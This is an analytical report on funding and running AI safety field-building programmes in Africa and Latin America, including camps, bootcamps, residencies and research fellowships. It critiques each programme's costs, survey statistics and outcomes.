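Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 to projects that bring people into work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* sets no regional limit or preference. Its examples include ML4Good's bootcamps around the world and a group in Tokyo. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a separate Coefficient Giving call worth $10 million to $30 million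 for work on AI, health and wellbeing, with particular attention to low- and middle-income countries. The call covered field-building and policy but closed to applications in August 2026.

CEA has tried both to concentrate on hubs and to spread across regions. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (CEA Groups Team, Joris and colleagues, 2024) describes basic support for groups everywhere and intensive support for a few selected universities. In its report on 2025, CEA says it sometimes favoured those universities, even when they added few people to its headline figures, because they had so many talented students. It also increased the number of its summits from three to nine. According to CEA's *Program Manager, Global Groups*, its mentoring scheme for organisers reached 223 people in 50 countries in 2025.

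CEA's funding for professional city and national groups has been more concentrated. The grants totalled over $2.5 million a year across 14 locations, including New York, Washington, London and India, when CEA advertised for someone to help run them. The scheme still takes no new applicants. By 2026 CEA had also ended or handed over most of the coaching and other non-financial support that came with the grants, partly because a group's success depends heavily on its leader and CEA couldn't find a model to copy from place to place. Zach and Oscar's *Stewardship* makes growth the centre of CEA's strategy for 2025 and 2026 but takes no position on where that growth should happen.

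An organiser in Kampala can therefore apply to Coefficient Giving's main field-building programme, but has no reserved share of its funding and competes with organisers in Berkeley. The application would be stronger if it included set-up costs in the cost per fellow and gave some evidence that the fellows wouldn't have entered the field anyway.

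## Running a short camp, course or residency: Brazil, South Africa and Zanzibar

The cheapest way to try out a new region is usually to gather a few dozen people there for between a day and three months. Students can spare a week without giving up a job or a degree, and organisers can see their work before anyone promises a long stipend. But a week rarely changes a career by itself, so a lot depends on how organisers recruit participants and what they offer them afterwards.

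Condor Camp is the best-documented example. Brazilians founded the Condor Initiative, which ran three camps for Brazilian university students and then took the format to South Africa. It also planned a three-day camp in Singapore for December 2024. Condor Global's sign-up form lists Oxford, Mexico City, São Paulo and Aranwa Valley as earlier locations, so the camps for Brazilian students were not all held in Brazil.

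### How Condor Camp worked

Condor Camp looked for talented students who were curious about AI safety but had no clear way into it. For South Africa, the organisers planned to advertise at leading universities, take advice from recruiters at similar programmes and choose people who were new to the field. Choosing newcomers should increase the camp's counterfactual effect, because a student who has already chosen an AI safety career has less to gain from the week.

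Admitting newcomers also makes the results look worse, because they have more to learn and more of them will lose interest. ML4Good (2026) instead asks for bootcamp participants who have already taken a course, joined a group or read widely. Its graduates should reach jobs sooner even if the teaching is no better. A donor who ranks the two programmes by job placements would partly be comparing their admission rules.

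The third camp, in Mexico City in February 2024, had 17 places for Brazilians. The university FGV says seven went to scholarship students at its school of applied mathematics. impactRIO, a student AI safety group in Rio de Janeiro, reports that five of its members got into Condor Camp that year, along with six other students it reached through wider advertising. If all 11 went to Mexico City, impactRIO found most of the Brazilian participants.

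At least two schemes pay for students, many of them olympiad medallists from other parts of Brazil, to live in Rio. Condor was therefore recruiting partly among students whom others had already identified. This is a cheap and sensible way to recruit, but it does little for an equally able student in Manaus who never entered an olympiad.

The week combined lectures on governance and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) with career workshops, exercises led by visiting speakers and short talks by the participants. In Mexico City, the students also wrote proposals for projects to finish at home, then attended a Latin American effective altruism conference. Two alumni of earlier camps returned, one as a mentor and the other as a facilitator. The South African plan had six speakers, four organisers and three volunteers for 22 students, which helps explain why a camp costs so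 much more per day than a conference.

After the camp, the local group AI Safety Cape Town was to keep in touch with the South African students, tell them about openings and encourage them to apply for one within 6 to 12 months. The organisers also budgeted $8,000 for small project grants.

Condor's list of ways the camp could fail begins with students finding the ideas too weird. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico warned newcomers, including some Condor participants, that AI safety was like a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. One of the people behind the Brazilian camps thought these warnings had already put some students off. For South Africa, the organisers' answer was to present the subject scientifically, involve respected organisations and invite students to attack the arguments.

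### What the Brazilian students did next

Condor surveyed its second cohort after 12 months and its third after six, and 70% of the alumni replied. Of these, 76% agreed that the camp had contributed to their progress in AI safety. Among respondents from the third cohort, 90% agreed, perhaps because the camp had improved or because they remembered it better.

Condor Camp also reports what its alumni were doing:

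- 32% had shifted towards a career in AI safety.
- 25% were working on community building.
- 23% were doing some AI safety research.
- 4% held an AI safety position.

The examples of "positions" are a research assistant at GovAI (a policy research organisation) and a fellow at SPAR, so even the 4% includes temporary training posts. People who have lost interest are also less likely to answer a survey. If the 32% is a share of those who replied, and nobody else changed direction, the true share is about 22%.

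In the third cohort, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar results without the camp, though they could only guess. Condor had not asked earlier cohorts this question. More concretely, two students wrote a handbook on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside, and started a class on it within their degree at FGV. The class can keep reaching new students after the camp's money runs out.

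When Open Philanthropy made its first grant in June 2023, it described the camp as a place to discuss existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Condor was then moving towards AI safety, which had become much easier to talk about since the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy made a larger grant of $652,465 in 2024. The two grants total about $954,000, which would pay for more than 15 camps at the price of the South African one. Condor ran far fewer, so much of the money presumably paid for salaries and other programmes. A funder should ask for the organisation's whole budget as well as the cost of the event.

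Condor Camp has since wound down, and only its alumni and the groups it helped to start remain from its work in Brazil. Buenos Aires now probably has the largest AI safety community in Latin America.

impactRIO is one of those groups. It began in July 2023 with help from Condor and others, and in its first year 26 people finished at least one of its courses, most of them second-year students. Each course had ten sessions. The organisers first ran one-hour sessions in pairs because the term was short, then settled on 90 minutes as the best length. They also put a half-hour break between the governance class and the technical one so that the two groups could meet over snacks.

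Members often hadn't done the reading, and facilitators who had trained to lead discussions struggled to teach technical material. The university then objected to the group's existence and temporarily withdrew all support. The organisers had assumed that the university would pass their requests on to every relevant office, and they learned to check that each office had seen them.

The group did get members into further programs, with five of 11 applicants accepted to Condor Camp and three of eight to ML4Good. But its director knew of only about five Brazilians working full time on AI safety research, and no professor at the university could supervise such work. The director found it hard to persuade gifted students already doing AI research to switch to safety when there was no clear path to show them.

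### Twenty-four students in South Africa

Condor Camp ran its South African camp in November 2024 with 24 participants. It reports spending $61,004, or about $2,540 per person, against a budget of roughly $70,000. But the listed items add up to about $66,400, which would be nearly $2,770 per person. More than half went on the venue and catering. The list has no line for Condor's own salaries or for the project grants in the original plan.

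Eight participants, a third of the total, went on to apply for entry-level openings, including a fellowship at Anthropic. All eight passed the first screening, but only two (8% of all participants) advanced to later stages. Another two worked on evaluations for the UK's AI Security Institute through AI Safety Cape Town. Two out of eight is a decent result for such competitive openings, but with so few people it could easily be luck.

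The new groups may matter more because they can find students whom a camp would miss. Four participants founded the first AI safety group at the University of the Witwatersrand, and two founded the first at Stellenbosch University. Both groups depend on their founders, who will soon graduate.

Condor also asked participants before and after the camp what was keeping them out of the field:

| Perceived barrier | Before | After |
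|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 15 people (60%) | 8 people (32%) |
| Lack of contacts | 11 (44%) | 9 (36%) |
| Unclear career path | 11 (44%) | 8 (32%) |
| Funding | 5 (20%) | 10 (40%) |

The week seems to have helped most with knowledge, as one would expect. The number of participants worried about funding doubled, which isn't necessarily a bad sign. People who know little about a field have no reason to worry about how to pay for a career in it, and participants may have learned at the camp how few paid openings there are. Still, it was a bad time to have no visible project grants. An organiser who expects the same reaction could reserve a tenth of the budget for such grants and announce on the last day how to apply.

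The percentages are based on different numbers of respondents. The barrier figures imply 25 respondents, one more than the reported number of participants, while the career figures fit 24. When Condor asked how the camp compared with similar experiences, seven people gave it three out of five. Condor reports this as 38.89%, which implies only 18 answers. The 83.33% who would recommend the camp to friends would then be 15 out of 18, with six participants not answering. The average overall rating was 4.71 out of 5, so a few people apparently enjoyed the camp but weren't sure they would recommend it to friends.

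### Zanzibar, and an office that never opened

A residency gives people far more time together, usually with less teaching. The 2023 EA Africa Residency Fellowship offered up to 20 people ten weeks in Zanzibar, with free housing, a co-working space, a living stipend and Swahili lessons. Daniel Yu, the founder of the African technology company Wasoko, guaranteed the funding. Anne Nganga, a Kenyan member of EA Nairobi, ran the programme. The residency began two months after FTX collapsed, and private funding probably helped it go ahead as planned.

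Residents spent the mornings on work they had brought with them, ate lunch together, and usually had about three hours of talks or group discussion in the afternoon. When a prospective applicant asked whether the programme would fund fellows' ideas afterwards, Nganga replied that it aimed to provide support and build connections, which is reasonable but hard to check.

A newsletter published a favourable account of the residency, based on an interview with Nganga. She called Fumba, the town where the residents lived, the "perfect compromise" between reasonable cost and their needs. One resident publicly disagreed, writing that Fumba was arguably what the residents had disliked most and that the rosy description left out the problems and the lessons. The resident accepted that there had been good reasons for choosing the town but didn't explain what was wrong with it. They also thought the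 groups emerging in cities such as Abuja and Nairobi were a better sign of the movement's health in Africa.

The number of residents is uncertain, as the newsletter's author gave it as 18 and the critic as about 15. Nganga spoke of friends for life and of plans for a local group and a self-sustaining pan-African one, but the organisers don't seem to have published any study of what the residents did afterwards.

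The lack of evidence affected later plans. Another organiser had proposed a co-working office for effective altruists in Cape Town, starting with six months in a rented space for about 25 people. It would have given priority to people from low- and middle-income countries without a hub, and to people from places with cold, dark winters. The organiser hoped that 75 to 100 people would be working there by 2035.

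A Cape Town resident who had helped launch a pan-African start-up incubator there objected that giving visiting members a place to work and spreading the movement among Africans were two different projects. They said Cape Town would be very pleasant for the visitors, but Lagos, Nairobi or even Johannesburg would be a better base for outreach. The incubator's team had concluded that being in Cape Town was nice for their lives but worse for their mission. Someone else replied that power cuts in Lagos, sometimes 20 hours a day, would make an office there expensive to run.

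The office never opened. The organiser didn't have time to run it, since other residencies had needed several staff. A fellowship in Mexico was also competing for the same people, with a stronger team and a conference nearby. Looking back, the organiser said they probably wouldn't try again after the fall in funding, and would first want to see data on the residencies in Prague, Mexico City and Zanzibar.

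### Spreading a course over six months

Future Academy spread its teaching over half a year, from October 2022 to April 2023, rather than a week. It included four in-person weekends, monthly online events, six coaching sessions and a project with a mentor. It was open to people from anywhere, though many of its fellows came from Europe, including about 40% from the south and east of the continent. About 400 people applied, 25 started and 21 finished. It cost around $11,000 per fellow, including staff pay.

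Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* is unusual because it has a comparison group. The organisers surveyed the 30 best applicants they had rejected, leaving out people who were already heavily involved in effective altruism, and offered each a $20 gift card. Fourteen replied, of whom ten had done nothing similar in the meantime.

The organisers then scored everyone's expected career contribution as 0, 1, 2 or 10. A 10 meant that someone was in a junior role in a priority area, or had a good chance of contributing at a senior level later. The fellows' total score rose from 28 to 79. The organisers scaled up the rejected applicants' scores to represent 21 people, got a total of 46.5, and concluded that this group had done about 40% worse.

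The real gap is probably smaller. The fellows' 79 points come from 25 people, evidently including the four who dropped out, so the two totals cover groups of different sizes. The scaling also turned two people with a score of 2 into five, but multiplying by 1.5 gives three. Correcting both errors gives averages of 3.2 points per fellow and 2.1 per rejected applicant, a gap of about 34%.

Most of the remaining gap depends on a few people. Five of the 25 fellows had a score of 10 at the end, but one had started with it. Two of the 14 rejected applicants also had a 10. The organisers had chosen the fellows over the other applicants and assigned the scores themselves, so some of the gap would probably have existed without Future Academy. They acknowledge that they were biased and that the comparison could have been much more rigorous. The comparison is still better evidence than any of the African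 or Latin American camps have produced, and it cost almost nothing to collect.

Impact Academy also cites 80,000 Hours' finding that the most important career changes took a median of two years to show up. If that applies here, an evaluation at the end of the course and Condor's surveys after 6 and 12 months were all too early to catch most of them.

The report also describes three fellows' difficult experiences with one organiser, whom they found too intense about the movement's ideas, unprofessional and judgmental. This made them less willing to get involved. The organisation consulted about ten people and decided to keep the organiser, who had written a plan for improving. A small residential programme in a country with only one group should probably name someone outside the team to hear such complaints, because a participant who falls out with the organisers may have no other group to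 turn to.

### Bootcamps in Brazil and Colombia

ML4Good ran its bootcamp in Brazil in July 2024 in partnership with Condor. The course lasted ten days and required some coding experience. Participants built GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch, trained a model with human feedback and tried methods for examining a model's inner workings. The course also included talks on governance, an afternoon of reading research papers, a project of two and a half days, and career planning at the end. ML4Good used the same design in Colombia in April 2025, in partnership with AI Safety Colombia.

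A bootcamp costs about €30,000 on average, though the organisation has run one with 20 people for €22,000. That is €1,100 to €1,500 per participant, excluding most travel. Staff are the largest expense, followed by the venue, which is much cheaper in Brazil or Colombia than in Britain. A typical round attracts 130 to 150 applications. Because language models have made written answers harder to judge, the organisers now interview about 40 applicants for 15 minutes each, mainly about their motivation and plans.

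ML4Good says its alumni have gone to places including the UK's AI Security Institute, the European Commission and MATS, but it gives no numbers and doesn't separate Latin American alumni from European ones. It offers little follow-up beyond updates and occasional meetings, so the local partner has to provide any further support.

Several short programmes can help the same person, as they did the late Fernando Avalos. He replicated a paper on the inner workings of language models during Carreras con Impacto's 14-week mentoring programme, which asks Latin American students for at least ten hours a week. He also won a place at ML4Good and co-founded the Colombian AI safety group. These achievements cannot fairly be credited to any one programme alone.

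### Events of a day or a weekend

The first EA South Africa Summit brought 52 people to Cape Town on 5 October 2024 for talks, workshops and one-to-one meetings about poverty, animal welfare, biosecurity and AI. Florens, Khadir and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective for Inaugural EA SA Summit 2024*, put the cost at about $131 per person, excluding the organisers' pay. More than two thirds of this went on travel support. Four people spent about 700 hours in total on the event, or more than 13 hours per attendee, so paying them even $10 an hour would have doubled the cost.

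Everyone who answered the survey intended to do something as a result. Four planned to start a new group, four to find a collaborator and one to apply for a full-time job. The average recommendation score was 9.88 out of 10. These figures suggest that very few people responded, perhaps eight or nine, since seven scores of 10 and one of 9 would average 9.88. The respondents may also have been the keenest people there.

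Of the 14 people accepted with travel support, 11 came, compared with 23 of the 103 accepted without it. Of the 80 in the second group who didn't come, 61 had asked for travel money. Late acceptances and emails that went to spam kept some people away too. Florens and colleagues had trouble with reimbursement and hope to pay for travel upfront at future events.

A weekend hackathon costs even less and lets organisers see what participants can do. *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* (Gelves, 2026) describes renting a large house where teams had 48 hours to write a research report. Of 179 applicants for about 40 places, Gelves accepted around 60 to allow for dropouts, and 33 came. The weekend cost $3,430, or $104 per participant, not counting Gelves's unpaid work or the prizes and judging, which Apart Research covered for all 17 hubs.

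Most participants had never done AI safety research, but 25 of them submitted a report. Three of the hub's 11 projects ranked in the top 5% of the 216 entries, and two won prizes. The prizes are weaker evidence than the rankings because Apart reserved three of the six for Latin America, and all the competition came from other Global South hubs. Even so, a weekend like this could be a cheap first round of selection for a longer fellowship.

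Gelves particularly credits an application question that asked what problem people wanted to work on and how they would begin. The weekend also had avoidable failures: a weak opening session, unreliable internet and no list of participants to help people form teams. Afterwards, 14 of the 16 people who answered a survey said they were trying to move into AI safety. Gelves had a full-time job and could do little to help them outside evenings and weekends.

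### Choosing a format

Published costs are a poor guide to choosing between these programmes because each leaves out something different.

| Programme | Time together | People | Reported cost per person | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bogotá hackathon hub | A weekend | 33 | $104 | Organiser's time, prizes, judging |
| EA South Africa Summit | 1 day | 52 | $131 | Organisers' time |
| ML4Good | 8 to 10 days | About 20 | €1,100 to €1,500 | Most travel |
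| Condor Camp South Africa | 7 days | 24 | $2,540 | Condor's salaries, apparently |
| Future Academy | Four weekends in six months | 21 | $11,000 | Nothing obvious |
| Zanzibar residency | About 10 weeks | 15 to 18 | No published figure | |

A summit or hackathon is the best thing to fund first in a country where the funder knows almost nobody. The funder learns how many people will turn up and, at a hackathon, how well they work. These events usually fail the week after, when everyone is enthusiastic but the volunteers go back to their jobs. Paying one organiser for three months afterwards would probably do more good than doubling the size of the event.

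Camps suit able students who have heard a little about AI safety but have never met anyone who works on it. They can also produce local founders, as in South Africa. They fail when organisers invite people who would have entered the field anyway, or when newcomers finish the week with a new ambition and no money to pursue it. Organisers should delay a camp until they have a local partner, some follow-up money and a list of realistic openings.

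A technical bootcamp is better for people who have already made up their minds and need skills quickly. But it trains more junior researchers, and the field already has many. ML4Good now offers a governance track, which may be a better choice for a region whose likely recruits are officials or lawyers.

Weekly university courses like impactRIO's are the cheapest way to find people year after year, but they need a university's permission and new student leaders every couple of years. A six-month course of occasional weekends is easier for people with jobs and gives them time to change their minds. But it is expensive, and an overbearing organiser can do damage for much longer.

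A residency best suits people who already have a project but lack colleagues. It is a weak way to introduce beginners, who don't yet have a project to work on. Location matters more than it would for a week-long camp, so the organisers should ask likely residents about it before signing a lease. They should also decide at the start what they hope to see a year later, such as three collaborations still running, and publish the result even if none are.

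## Running a paid research fellowship: ILINA and the Cape Town programme

A week-long camp is long enough to find out whether a student enjoys AI safety, but finding out whether they can do research takes months of paid work. Two African programmes provide this in very different ways. ILINA, based in Kenya, is part-time, mostly remote and open only to Africans. The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship brought ten people from eight countries to Cape Town to work full time from January to April 2026.

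### The parts of a research fellowship

Most research fellowships consist of a stipend, a mentor, a research manager, a project and a final output. The stipend lets fellows turn down other paid work.

The mentor is an experienced researcher, usually employed elsewhere, who helps choose the question and can tell whether the results mean anything. Mentor and fellow often meet only once a week. The mentor's opinion may matter more to the fellow's career than the paper does.

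The research manager supports the fellow between those meetings. In Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, the managers gave research guidance, career coaching and help with projects. A good manager also notices when someone has been stuck for a week and is too embarrassed to tell a famous mentor. Mentors can advise fellows in a new region by video call, but it's harder to notice this kind of problem from a distance.

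Programmes differ most in how they choose projects. For 2026, the ILINA Program published seven areas for governance research and left applicants to find their own questions within them. One area is whistleblowing. The law often protects only employees who had a "reasonable belief" that something was wrong, and it isn't clear what counts as reasonable when experts disagree about whether an AI system is dangerous. ILINA wants proposals that identify one such unresolved question, explain why earlier research hasn't settled it, and show who would gain or lose protection.

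PIBBSS, a fellowship for researchers from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy, develops a project with applicants over several interviews instead of expecting them to arrive with one. The organisers find a mentor at the same time. ILINA's method tests whether applicants can spot a good question, a large part of research, but it favours people who already know the literature. The PIBBSS method suits newcomers better but takes far more of the organisers' time.

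Fellows can produce a paper, a blog post, a poster or a piece of software. AE Studio's *AIAF Fellowship 2026* describes an eight-week remote programme in which every team works towards a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish, and writes a paper only if the research supports one. That order seems sensible because three months is short for a paper, and a fellow who spends all of it on experiments may leave with no written work to show an employer.

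### How ILINA works

ILINA's coordinator, Cecil Abungu, studied law in Nairobi and at Harvard and is now a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*.

Open Philanthropy granted Abungu $294,000 for a research fellowship on effective altruism and longtermism, aimed at advanced undergraduates and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. Open Philanthropy's description of the grant is undated and doesn't name ILINA, but the grant almost certainly funded it, since Abungu coordinates ILINA and the programme recruits the same kind of people. The emphasis on longtermism suggests that the grant dates from the programme's early years. It would have covered 84 stipends at the 2024 rate, so much of it presumably went on staff and other costs.

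In 2024, undergraduates could take ILINA's 12-week seminar. Recent graduates could apply for the fellowship, which consisted of the seminar followed by a mentored research project from September to November. One Health and Development Initiative's *Application Open for ILINA Fellowship 2024* lists a time commitment of at least five hours a week for the seminar and 20 for the project. Each fellow received $3,500.

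These hours make the fellowship possible for someone who is finishing a degree, has a part-time job or looks after a parent. Remote work also means a fellow in Accra doesn't need a visa. However, ILINA's fellows meet in person only occasionally, instead of eating lunch together for three months, so they have fewer of the unplanned conversations from which newcomers learn much about a field.

Abungu's *ILINA 4.0. Seminar Schedule & Syllabus* sets out the 2025 course, which assumes very little prior knowledge and starts with what a computer is. By the sixth week, students are discussing how much evidence a government should need before it imposes stricter rules on AI companies. In the ninth, they study who should pay when an AI system causes harm, using a Canadian case about an airline chatbot that misled a passenger about a refund. The last three weeks cover choosing a research question, reviewing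 the evidence, and writing up and promoting the results, skills that many short fellowships leave people to pick up as they go along.

Abungu warns that the classes will refer most often to the United States and the European Union, where most of the important companies and laws are. The syllabus also covers whether people exaggerate the dangers of advanced AI, but the discussion between Arvind Narayanan and Melanie Mitchell, two well-known sceptics of AI hype, is only optional reading. A funder who hopes that African fellows will challenge the field's assumptions might ask for it to be compulsory.

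### From effective altruism to AI

ILINA has narrowed its focus to AI. In 2024, it invited projects on animal welfare and pandemics as well as AI. Its 2025 seminar had nine weeks on AI governance and none on animals. The programme's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a list of research questions for applicants, includes biology only in the problem of preventing people from using AI to carry out biological attacks. All seven governance areas for 2026 are about AI, and the programme now describes itself on *ilinaprogram.org* as a platform for Africans to work on AI safety.

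Three of those seven areas are explicitly about Africa or the wider Global South: African AI policy, the influence of EU law on poorer countries, and risks specific to those countries. The other four, such as the legal treatment of AI agents, are not tied to any region.

The 2026 fellowship had a governance track and a technical track. According to the *Junior Research Fellowship* listing on effective altruism's opportunities board, governance applicants needed a background in the social sciences or humanities, while technical applicants needed Python and quantitative skills. The governance track adds less to the surplus of junior technical researchers than the technical track does, but a few months of legal research can't replace experience in government.

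Concentrating on AI makes the programme easier to run because everyone can use the same seminar, the mentors know one another's work, and fellows can criticise each other's drafts. But it makes the programme less useful to people with other interests. Some of ILINA's early alumni went on to Animal Advocacy Africa's training scheme, and a graduate in Nairobi who wants to do the same now has less reason to apply to ILINA. ILINA is no longer the general effective altruism programme that some donors remember.

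Some of the research questions also take their conclusions for granted. One on the 2025 list is how to make governments in the Global South more concerned about existential risks from AI, which assumes that they should be. A fellow might reasonably first ask how concerned a government with a failing power grid ought to be. That question isn't on the list, though ILINA might accept it because it invites other strong projects on AI safety.

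### How much to pay

ILINA advertised a $5,000 stipend for 2026, up from $3,500 in 2024. The project period also grew from three months to four, so hourly pay for project work hardly changed. In a Manifund appeal the same year, Abungu asked for enough money to pay each fellow $12,000, in line with other AI safety fellowships.

| Programme | Stipend | Project hours | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
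| ILINA, 2024 | $3,500 | 260 | $13 |
| ILINA, 2026, as advertised | $5,000 | 350 | $14 |
| ILINA, 2026, as proposed | $12,000 | 350 | $34 |
| Cape Town, 2026 | $9,000 | 520 | $17 |
| AIAF, 2026 | $12,000 | 320 | $38 |

The hours are estimates, based on ILINA's minimum of 20 a week during the project and 40 a week for the full-time programmes. ILINA fellows who work more than the minimum earn less per hour, and the table excludes ILINA's seminar hours. Cape Town fellows also got accommodation and some meals, which would bring their rate to about $23 an hour if counted.

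The proposed stipend is therefore close to what the AIAF Fellowship pays for remote work and well above the rate in Cape Town. It could still be right, because a technical track needs people like software engineers in Lagos with foreign clients, who may earn more than $14 an hour. But $60,000 would pay the stipends of 12 fellows at $5,000 or five at $12,000. Before choosing, a donor should ask how many people turned ILINA down or left partway through because of money. If hardly anyone did, more places would probably do more good than higher pay.

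Manifund approved the appeal, and Abungu then asked how to have the money sent to ILINA's fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives and administers donations for a project. It's unclear how much the appeal raised or whether any fellow has received $12,000. One supporter, Tzu Kit Chan, had seen Abungu's earlier work and described the donation as a bet on the founder. Small programmes often raise money this way, which favours founders whom donors already know over equally good organisers they have never met.

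### Where ILINA's alumni went

By early 2024, alumni had gone on to a research fellowship at GovAI, the AI Futures Fellowship and the animal advocacy scheme. All three are further training rather than permanent jobs. In the 2026 appeal, ILINA said it had since helped people join top fellowships and work at leading AI governance organisations, but it gave no names or numbers.

Gathoni Ireri, a psychology graduate who studies how policy could reduce manipulation by AI systems, is one person who can be traced. Tech Policy Press' *Gathoni Ireri* describes Ireri as a junior research scholar at ILINA and a research assistant at the University of Cape Town's AI Initiative, a partner in the Cape Town fellowship. The two programmes are therefore already part of the same small network, and a success in one may be partly due to the other.

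ILINA doesn't seem to have published the size of any of its cohorts, so outsiders can't judge its record. A handful of good placements would be impressive from 15 fellows but ordinary from 100. A prospective donor could most usefully ask for a spreadsheet covering the five cohorts ILINA has recruited, with one line per fellow showing what they did before the programme and what they do now. It would take a few days to compile.

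### Ten fellows in Cape Town

Four organisations shared the work in Cape Town. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, the Cooperative AI Foundation provided funding and oversaw the research, and the university's AI Initiative was the academic host. The organisers adapted the fellowship model of the fourth, Principles of Intelligence, the organisation behind PIBBSS.

The fellows worked mainly on three subjects:

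- **Multi-agent safety**, which includes preventing AI systems from colluding with each other in dangerous ways.
- **Gradual disempowerment**, the possibility that people slowly lose influence over their societies as AI takes over more of the work.
- **AI for human cooperation**, such as tools that help large groups to reach agreement.

More than 1,000 people had applied to the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship before the deadline, and the organisers accepted about one in 100. The fellowship also offered $200 to anyone who referred a successful candidate. At that acceptance rate, the average referral had an expected value of about $2, so the offer made sense only for people who knew someone exceptional, which the organisers may have intended.

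The programme was limited more by money than by applicants. In an appeal on Manifund, the organisers explained that they wanted 12 to 15 fellows but could afford only six. They had $30,000 from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and a conditional pledge of $100,000 from the Cooperative AI Foundation, enough for six fellows at $20,500 each. They regarded the small cohort as their most urgent risk, because fellows learn from one another and a main aim was to build an international network connected to Cape Town. Their worry was reasonable, since six people can form only 15 different pairs and 15 people can form 105, though more pairs don't guarantee more friendships.

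The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, and the computing company Lambda donated processing time. The programme ended up with ten fellows. Adding another five would have cost about $100,000 and required no further spending on recruitment. With more than 1,000 applicants, the fifteenth-best was probably nearly as good as the tenth.

The organisers published the budget as percentages. The dollar figures below apply those percentages to $20,500.

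| Item | Share | Per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| Stipend | 46% | $9,430 |
| Accommodation | 10% | $2,050 |
| Research managers' salaries | 9% | $1,845 |
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | 8% | $1,640 |
| Buffer | 6% | $1,230 |
| Travel | 5% | $1,025 |
| Meals | 4% | $820 |
| Other operating costs | 4% | $820 |
| Retreat | 3% | $615 |
| Computing | 2% | $410 |
| Office space | 2% | $410 |
| Memorabilia | 1% | $205 |

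Nearly two thirds of the budget goes on the fellows' pay, housing, travel and food. Recruiting only people who already live in Cape Town would save at most the travel and housing costs, which are 15% of the budget.

The budget includes only about $18,000 for research managers for ten fellows, which isn't much given how much a fellowship depends on them. AI Safety South Africa also had $117,000 from Open Philanthropy for its general costs, which may have paid for some of the staff time. An organisation without such a grant should expect to spend more. The fiscal sponsor's fee would take about $16,000, almost as much as the managers, so a group that plans to run a fellowship every year should find out whether it can register as a charity itself.

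The budget has no line for mentors, who were presumably volunteers or working on their employers' time. The Cooperative AI Foundation names eight of them, including Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. That is a remarkable list for a first programme with ten fellows, but none of the eight works at an African institution. The local expertise came from people such as Claude Formanek, a doctoral student at the University of Cape Town and one of the research managers. Some of these local researchers will have to become mentors if the programme is to continue without relying on the goodwill of foreign ones.

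### What the fellows produced

The programme opened with a retreat and closed with a showcase at the university for more than 80 guests. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low presented Habermolt, a tool for testing whether AI agents can find out what people think and represent them faithfully in a debate with other agents. Omer Abead presented a benchmark that measures whether an agent in a network can judge when sharing private information is appropriate. For example, an assistant that books a doctor's appointment may need to tell the clinic's agent about an illness but shouldn't tell the taxi company's agent.

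Akash Kundu worked on similarity-based cooperation, an idea from game theory. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But suppose two AI agents learn that they make decisions in almost the same way. If one betrays, the other probably will too, so both have a reason to cooperate. This could matter if many companies use copies or close variants of the same model.

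Running the programme in person also had wider benefits. Visiting researchers could go to a nearby university for the day as a group, which isn't possible in a remote programme. On 27 March, while the fellows were still in the country, AI Safety South Africa and the Policy Innovation Lab held a workshop at Stellenbosch University where researchers shared work on AI safety and governance.

A prototype, a benchmark and a set of posters are decent output for three months' work. The quality of the research will become clearer when other people use it or build on it. Leo Hyams, who runs AI Safety South Africa, called the outcomes "phenomenal", but Hyams also organised the programme. The organisers had published an impact report by June 2026, less than two months after the fellowship ended, which was far too early to show whether it had changed anyone's career.

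### Open to Africans or located in Africa

The ten fellows in the Cape Town cohort came from eight countries, two of them African (South Africa and Sudan). The number of African fellows isn't public, but if each fellow counted towards one country, at least six came from the other six countries, so between two and four were African. The cohort's budgeted cost was $205,000, so for a donor who cared only about training Africans, the cost per African fellow would have been between about $51,000 and $103,000.

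That calculation is unfair to the programme, because its other aims, such as producing good research and building Cape Town into a hub, benefit from foreign fellows. An open competition probably also helped attract mentors, since a researcher at DeepMind with one free hour a week wants the strongest student available. The African fellows also gained, because they spent three months with peers from seven other countries and nobody can suggest that they got in through a weaker competition.

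With the open rule, the organisers gave up control over who benefits. African applicants had to compete with people from Oxford and Stanford, who may have had years of good supervision. The University of Cape Town tried to allow for this by inviting people at any career stage and promising that potential would count for more than current position. But potential is harder to judge from an application form than a publication record. We can't tell whether two to four places was a good result for African applicants without knowing how many applied.

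The hub may also lose most of its new researchers when the programme ends. A fellow from Switzerland could enjoy their time in Cape Town, then go home and never work with anyone there again.

ILINA's rule guarantees that every stipend goes to an African and lets the organisers teach at the right level. Many able law graduates need to start with what a computer is, and an international research fellowship could hardly begin there. ILINA can also choose people earlier, before they have anything impressive to put on a CV, because its applicants don't compete with Stanford's.

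But its fellows miss the chance to work alongside people from elsewhere. Some employers are also more likely to find their credentials unfamiliar and hard to judge, unless their mentors are well known.

A rule based on origin also has to define "African", which could mean citizens of African countries, people who live there or people who grew up there. A Ghanaian doctoral student in Boston meets the first definition but not the second, while the reverse is true of an Indian citizen who has always lived in Nairobi. As with the survey figures, the best definition depends on what the donor wants, but if it includes the diaspora, many of the places may go to Africans already in Boston and London.

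Organisers can use more than one admission rule for the same cohort. A programme with 12 places could set a minimum standard for everyone, reserve six places for people living in Africa who meet it, and open the other six to applicants from anywhere. Every fellow would have foreign colleagues, and donors would know in advance what they were funding. If fewer than six applicants living in Africa met the standard, the organisers would learn that they needed a preparatory course like ILINA's seminar.

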